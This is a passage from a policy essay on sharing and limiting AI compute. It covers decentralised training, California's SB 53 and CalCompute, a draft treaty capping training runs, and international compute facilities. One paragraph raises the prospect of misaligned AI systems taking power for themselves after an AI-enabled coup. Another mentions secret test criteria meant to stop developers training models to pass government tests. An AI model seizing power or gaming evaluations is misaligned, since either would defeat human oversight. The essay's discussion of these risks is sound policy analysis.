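in a year. So three of Europe's largest public machines, doing nothing else for a year, could just about produce one Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025. They would also have to solve the problem of training one model in Switzerland, Germany and England at once.

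Prime Intellect, an American startup, has worked on that problem. Exchanging results after every step, as chips in one building do, means sending about 40 gigabytes each time for a model with 10 billion parameters at 4 bytes each. That is far too much for an ordinary internet connection. For INTELLECT-1, which it released in November 2024, Prime Intellect let each site train its own copy of the model for 100 steps before comparing notes. If θ stands for the parameters all the sites started from, and θᵢ for those that site i ended with, the new shared version is roughly

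θ + η × average of (θᵢ − θ),

where η controls how far to move. The sites also rounded each number to a single byte. Exchanging a quarter as much data a hundredth as often reduces the traffic 400 times.

The method worked on up to 112 H100s on three continents, with 30 contributors. But INTELLECT-1 had only 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Apertus used about 100 times as much, and Grok 4 about 8,000 times. The later models in the series also relied on companies that publish their models' parameters. For INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines helped further train a model from Alibaba. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect started from another Chinese model and went back to a single cluster of 512 chips.

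Decentralised training is still the best protection against one owner switching everything off, because a run can continue when a site leaves. But it also weakens most of the conditions an operator might impose, because each owner sees only part of the job and may know nothing about the people running the rest. A group that UKRI had turned away could get chips from dozens of strangers, although so far it could train only a small model this way.

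National Compute plans a more conventional pool of chips. According to Antena 3, it will combine capacity from several cloud companies and laboratories, including Vultr and Crusoe, and customers will pay for what they use, reserve larger blocks or connect their own machines. It has 750 megawatts allocated so far and aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 750 megawatts would run over 500,000 H100s, 50 times the number of chips in Alps. In a year, they could do enough computation to train Grok 4 thirteen times.

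If this works, small developers could compete much more easily, since they would no longer have to negotiate with cloud companies that prefer bigger customers. Contracts spread among many suppliers might also survive the loss of one. But National Compute would decide who gets the pooled chips and on what terms, so it would itself become a new concentration of power. Prime Intellect has a milder version of the same problem, because it chooses which model its contributors train.

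National Compute is also offering government agencies a service called Grid Defense, which tests AI models before officials use them. Each agency gets its own secret criteria, so developers cannot train a model to pass, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), a Russian account of the plans. Secret tests are a good idea, but the AI companies would keep the final decision on deployment, and National Compute might be testing its own customers' models.

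### Public compute and state power

A public machine shifts some power from companies to whoever controls the machine. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to stage such a coup. A national cluster large enough to rival those of the leading companies would greatly help a head of state who attempted one. Alps is too small to pose much danger of this sort, but it is also too small to be a strong check on the companies.

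The Swiss arrangement has other safeguards. Universities lead the project, CSCS divides the machine among many sciences, and the team publishes its work, so the government has no secret version of Apertus that its opponents lack. A ministry that trained models for its own use on the same chips would offer none of these protections. Governments can also change the rules later, and a cabinet in a crisis cannot be relied on to leave a large supercomputer to scientists.

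America's Genesis Mission is further from the Swiss model. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. National Compute is not on the list, but a company called AMP is, with a pledge of the same size, $100 million. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* notes that it is unclear how the companies will set the capacity aside for scientists.

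Scientists will benefit if the chips arrive, but the programme looks weak or even counterproductive as a check on concentrated power. The administration gains influence over which researchers get compute, and the researchers come to depend on companies that might one day need independent scrutiny. An independent board that allocated the compute and published its decisions would reduce both problems.

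### More developers and more accidents

Even if widely held compute did weaken the leading companies, it might make the world less safe by adding developers. Each one may feel pressure to release its models before the others do, and each adds to the chance of an accident. Suppose every frontier developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them does is

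1 − 0.99^n

for n developers. With five developers it is about 5% a year, with 50 it is 39%, and with a thousand it is practically certain. The 1% is invented, and real developers copy each other's mistakes as well as each other's precautions. But the protection against a monopoly does not grow in the same way. Most of it comes from having a handful of rivals instead of one, and the fiftieth adds very little. This is a serious objection to Midha's hope for thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, if he means companies at the frontier.

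The objection that public computing speeds up an AI race is weak against Apertus, which is too far behind to hurry anyone. A fallback might slightly calm a race, because a government that does not fear losing access to AI has less reason to rush to build its own frontier model. The danger is that countries stop treating "sovereign AI" as modest insurance and start competing over it, each seeing a two-year lag as a failure.

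A balance of power also depends on defenders being able to match attackers, and Heim and Pilz doubt that AI would help defenders as much in biotechnology as in computer security. If a hundred groups could each design a dangerous virus, the 99 with good intentions might need months to make and distribute a vaccine against a virus released by the other one. Spreading that capability would lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk of an epidemic.

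The two sides agree on more than this suggests, because a coup could also lead to a loss of control over AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a version of the summary on the LessWrong forum, argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it a great deal and would have few other people to help supervise it. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. Someone who worries mainly about escaped models therefore also has reason to oppose extreme concentration of power.

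A sensible compromise is to spread the most dangerous capabilities only among institutions that already check one another, such as legislatures, courts and independent auditors. These institutions need enough compute to run and test a frontier model, which is far less than it takes to train one. Alps could run and test such a model today, but no company has given CSCS one.

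## California's SB 53 and a draft treaty: limiting compute while sharing it

A government can write limits and sharing into the same law. In September 2025, California adopted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which places duties on developers of the largest AI models and requires a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Two months later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, proposed a much stricter draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and inspected all but the smallest groups of AI chips.

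### What SB 53 requires of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

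SB 53 doesn't limit how much compute a company may use to train a model. Its compute threshold only determines who has to report. At specialist companies' September 2026 prices, the 70 million H100-hours needed to reach 10^26 would cost $140 million to $245 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 1% of that cost, and it applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. The law therefore relies mostly on publicity and on companies' reluctance to be caught breaking their own published promises.

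The Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also found that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Biological models may soon reach that point. Training Evo 2 used about 2% of the law's compute threshold, and training GenSLMs used less than 1/60,000 of it. Both might fall outside the law at any size, because its definition covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

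### CalCompute and its supporters

The same act creates a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a computing cluster. Universities and national laboratories would get four seats, labour organisations three, groups such as consumer advocates another three, and technical experts the remaining four. The cluster should belong to the University of California if possible, and it must have staff who can run it and train its users. The act does not specify its size.

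CalCompute is supposed to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the two aims the act requires it to pursue are research that benefits the public and wider access to compute. The act reserves no computing time for safety research and requires no check for misuse. The consortium could propose both, because it must recommend how to choose users and projects.

CalCompute's users would be unlikely to trigger SB 53's duties on frontier developers. Even if California built a machine as large as Isambard-AI, one project would need all of it for a year and a half to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. For now, the state can regulate frontier developers and subsidise computing for everyone else without the two policies conflicting.

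The two parts of the act appeal to somewhat different people. An analysis for the California Legislature lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project works on safety policy. The Economic Security Project, an affiliate of the first sponsor, campaigns for public investment and against monopolies, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?*. The coalition, a group of students, alumni and faculty who want the cluster built, bases its case mainly on economic power. It says Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two thirds of the cloud market, so an AI start-up's survival depends on their goodwill.

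There is also a safety argument for the cluster. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit EleutherAI, says in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) that companies may avoid publishing research that could lead to regulation or lawsuits, as tobacco companies did. EleutherAI wanted to know how to prevent a model from giving instructions for biological weapons. It built its own models from scratch because outsiders can't run such experiments on a company's closed model. Russell Wald of Stanford University adds that even the best-equipped universities typically have only a few hundred advanced GPUs.

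Combining reporting duties with a public computing cluster, CalCompute, probably helped SB 53 politically. Opponents of AI safety laws often complain that only big companies can afford to comply, and the cluster offers smaller developers something in return. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the reporting duties as a gain for transparency and CalCompute as a gain for innovation.

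### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried the same combination a year earlier in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), which both houses passed in August 2024. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the bill would have required frontier developers to adopt safety protocols, undergo annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours, and it also included plans for a CalCompute.

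The argument over SB 1047 was mostly about the duties it would have placed on AI developers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill because they feared catastrophic misuse and loss of control. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could falsely reassure the public, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

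SB 53 has the same gap. Newsom signed it anyway, presumably because reporting is a much lighter burden than audits and the other duties in SB 1047. Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 regulates, endorsed it.

### A cluster without money

The duties on developers took effect in January 2026, but the CalCompute part of the act has no effect until the Legislature funds it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition was still campaigning for that money. Its *What the Consortium Does* explains that the consortium cannot form without it. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. Campaigners have been researching the questions that report must answer, and they applied on Manifund for private donations to pay for their own. A privately funded report might persuade legislators, but it would not replace the official one.

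It is unclear whether the Legislature has provided any money since May. If it hasn't, the consortium will almost certainly miss its deadline.

CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California's community colleges have separately asked the state for $21 million next year for a more independent AI network. The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. At specialist companies' prices, $21 million would rent roughly 700 to 1,200 H100s for a year. The colleges would use open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Llama instead of building their own, mainly to save money and protect privacy. The network would give students a cheaper chatbot, but it would be much less useful to a group like EleutherAI that needs to train models from scratch.

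### What the draft treaty would allow

California's law does not limit the size of training runs, but the treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had earlier proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development that drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The 2025 draft would set the following limits.

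1. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips form a group if they are in one place, if fast links connect them, or if they work on the same job.
2. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.
3. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must submit their code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
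4. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
5. Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

Officials could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. The United States or China could veto any exception.

At the speed used throughout, the largest unmonitored cluster would provide

16 × 8,760 × (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

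in a year. Reaching the ban at 10^24 would take five years. Scher and colleagues say two years, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed, and a job that achieves half of that peak. Either way, someone with 16 chips could secretly train a model that needed approval, but would find it impractical to train one that the treaty bans.

| Work | FLOP | Under the treaty |
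|---|---|---|
| One Gemma Scope autoencoder with 131,000 features | 4.5 × 10^19 | No approval |
| GenSLMs (all general models) | 1.5 × 10^21 | No approval |
| One of Geodesic's models | 2.3 × 10^22 | Approval |
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | Approval |
| Evo 2 (largest version) | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without an exception |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10^24 | Banned without an exception |

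A university group with four A100s could keep them. The four chips have about as much capacity as 1.3 H100s and would need more than seven months to reach 10^22 FLOP in a single run. However, such a group usually gets its chips from a larger university cluster, and three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the limit. The university would have to declare a cluster of that size and might have to move it to an inspected data centre. Researchers who already log in from another building would notice little difference.

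Apertus could not continue as planned. The 70-billion-parameter model took nearly seven times as much computation as the ban allows. Version 1.5 would also have been illegal, because training the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens took

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP,

over eight times the cap on further training. Only the 8-billion-parameter version could have gone ahead, with inspectors present. The Swiss could still run the models they already have.

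GenSLMs would need no permission under the treaty, though they come closer to posing a biological hazard than Apertus does. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence rather than engineered viruses.

### Why the treaty also restricts research

A limit of 16 chips would not work for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

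The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research that could greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train. The restrictions would extend to decentralised training and more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which projects to forbid and which to allow under supervision.

The research restrictions would affect academics more than the limit on chips. FlashAttention's training experiments fell below 10^22 FLOP, but the method made training faster, so the office might well have forbidden it. DPO, which serves both safety and capability, would have been a difficult case. Interpretability and evaluation are not on the list of restricted subjects, and research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

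The restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Developing a new algorithm doesn't require a data centre that a satellite could spot. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers and on most researchers wanting to obey the law.

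Scher and colleagues accept that bans on research are usually a bad idea. They defend theirs on the grounds that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, a risk no government would tolerate from a nuclear plant. On that estimate, the lost papers and products matter little compared with the danger. People who think the chance is far lower will find those losses hard to justify. So will those who expect more capable AI systems to help solve the safety problems, a plan that Scher and colleagues call an irresponsible gamble.

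### Who would pay for each restriction

SB 53 takes some staff time at a few rich companies, and California's taxpayers would pay for CalCompute. The treaty would burden many more people. AI companies and chip makers would lose much of the growth their investors expect, and patients might wait longer for treatments that better models could help discover.

The treaty would also be harder on latecomers than on the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling the models they had trained before the ban, while a country without a strong model could no longer build one. That country could download open-weight models, but under the draft it would get access to closed ones only if their owners agreed.

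Countries that stayed out of the treaty would lose their supply of AI chips, though they might still rent monitored ones in member countries. If they tried to build superintelligence, the treaty would authorise sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The United States and China would pay for the treaty's institutions and hold a veto over the rules.

Governments have already resisted milder rationing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries, including India and Switzerland, would have faced a limit of about 50,000 advanced chips each over three years, with higher limits for governments and companies that accepted security conditions.

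The European Commission complained because the rule put some EU members in the favoured group and others in a lower one. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew it just before most of its requirements were due to apply, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

The ceiling would have affected few academics, since it was nearly five times the number of chips in Alps. It would mainly have burdened cloud companies and governments with large national plans. Those governments also had reason to object on principle, because the US government could have lowered the ceiling later.

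India pressed for wider access when it hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South. One of the summit's seven themes, "Democratizing AI Resources", was meant to promote affordable compute, data and models for countries that have little of their own. India already offers its researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 subsidised chips. If these were all H100s, together they could reach the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in 19 hours.

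Under the treaty, India would have to stop almost as soon as it had started, because of a danger that comes mostly from American and Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues would reply that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, including Indians, and that the treaty would stop those companies too. Both points seem right. A country in India's position could reasonably accept the limit and still demand a say in the rules and guaranteed access to existing models.

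### Pacing the frontier

Some proposals made in 2026 would slow only the leading companies. In an open letter, employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues on the blog Noahpinion, suggests a narrow way to prepare for such pacing. Its main authors work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

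One proposal would have the government specify when using AI to automate AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed that line would get incentives to move resources away from its riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The proposal is meant to avoid slowing the spread of existing models or concentrating power in a few companies.

A university group could carry on as before, because the trigger depends on what happens inside a frontier company, not on how many chips anyone owns. Outsiders might benefit if a company that had to cut back its riskiest research let them use some of its chips. Chinese users might be worse off, since Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead over China, and chip export controls are the obvious way to do that.

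Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, but they worry that public anger about AI could otherwise lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such bans would probably raise the price of renting chips, which would hurt a student with no budget more than a wealthy company.

They want Congress to require companies to report how they manage the risks of automated research. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

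### The CREATE AI Act

Congress is considering the two halves of California's law as separate bills. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan and leads the House version of the CREATE AI Act with Don Beyer. The Senate version, S.4441, would establish NAIRR in law and offer researchers, teachers and students computing time, datasets, training and structured access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

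The sponsors describe small users as people to help, not as a source of risk. Senator Cory Booker wants to stop a few large companies from shaping AI research by themselves, while Senator Todd Young wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Senator Martin Heinrich does mention safeguards. Technology industry associations back the bill, which would place no burden on their members and might bring some of them business.

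Separate bills let each proposal succeed or fail on its merits, but Congress could end up funding compute sharing or oversight without the other. A single act would not necessarily prevent that, since California has passed a law for CalCompute but has not funded it. The federal programme, NAIRR, is already running, but MeriTalk reports that it still had no permanent legal status in September 2026.

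### Exempting small users

The simplest compromise is to exempt small users, but these proposals define "small" very differently. The treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s, which could do 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The withdrawn export rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, mainly to benefit universities and hospitals. That many H100s could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough to train GPT-4. SB 53 exempts anyone who stays below 10^26 FLOP.

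Exempting academics from rules about frontier models makes good sense, because most are so far below the frontier that regulating them would add paperwork without making anyone safer. Even the treaty's low limit would allow most of the fine-tuning and analysis that university groups do. But its approval rule would affect controlled experiments like Geodesic's, because inspectors would have to examine the training data. That might be tolerable if inspectors answered within days, but the draft sets no deadline.

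Exemptions are also open to abuse. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s on three continents. Seven sites with 16 H100s each could have trained the same model, and each site would have looked exempt. Under the treaty, chips that work together count as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were working together.

An exemption based on size would also cover a small model of dangerous viruses, so it should exclude a short list of hazardous subjects, like the one suggested for UKRI. Regulators would also have to lower the size limit as algorithms improve.

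### Sharing models instead of chips

Another compromise is to give people access to good models and keep the chips where they are. This is often better value, especially for someone who wants help with code or a translation. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI cost at least $10 per user per month, CalMatters reports. For $10, a user could rent an H100 chip for only three to five hours.

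Access to models also adds less risk, because the owner can watch for misuse and close an account.

Model access doesn't suit every researcher. EleutherAI's experiment required control over what a model learned during training, which no chatbot subscription provides. Researchers who study a company's models may not want to depend on that company, which can also withdraw access, as Anthropic did with Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls. The CREATE AI Act would offer both computing time and structured access, which is better than making researchers choose.

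If the treaty came into force, models would matter more than chips, because nobody could use a large cluster to train a rival. The treaty would then need to add a requirement that owners let researchers and governments in other member countries use existing models on fair terms. Owners could do this through their own servers without handing over the parameters. Without such a requirement, India would give up its chance to build a strong model in return for only the possibility of buying access to someone else's.

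### International facilities

Governments could also build shared data centres and supervise them jointly. Scher and colleagues mention pooled resources as an early step towards their treaty, so that countries could benefit from AI without each paying for its own full programme. They don't say how the pool would work.

A rough calculation suggests that it would be affordable. Renting 10,000 H100s, slightly fewer chips than Alps has, would cost about $175 million to $307 million a year. Divided equally among 100 countries, that is $1.8 million to $3.1 million each. Every country would get 876,000 H100-hours, or

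876,000 × (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is slightly more than the treaty would allow for a single training run. A country that only wanted to adapt and run existing models could do a lot with that much compute.

One large site would be much easier for inspectors to monitor than a hundred small ones. A shared facility could also employ specialists to review biological projects of any size, which few national clusters could afford to do.

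The case for a shared facility is weaker without limits on compute elsewhere. The facility would then be one more large cluster, and researchers it turned away could rent chips from a company. It would still help poorer countries and might support safety research that nobody else would pay for, but it would do little to prevent dangerous training.

Members would find it hardest to agree on who controls the facility. The host country could seize the chips or cut off a rival's access, so members would be safer with sites in several countries. The treaty's American and Chinese vetoes would be a poor model for allocating computing time, because either government could deny it to a country it disliked. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote. A shared AI facility could also give each member one vote on allocations, while still letting American and Chinese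 inspectors stop a run that broke the treaty's limits.
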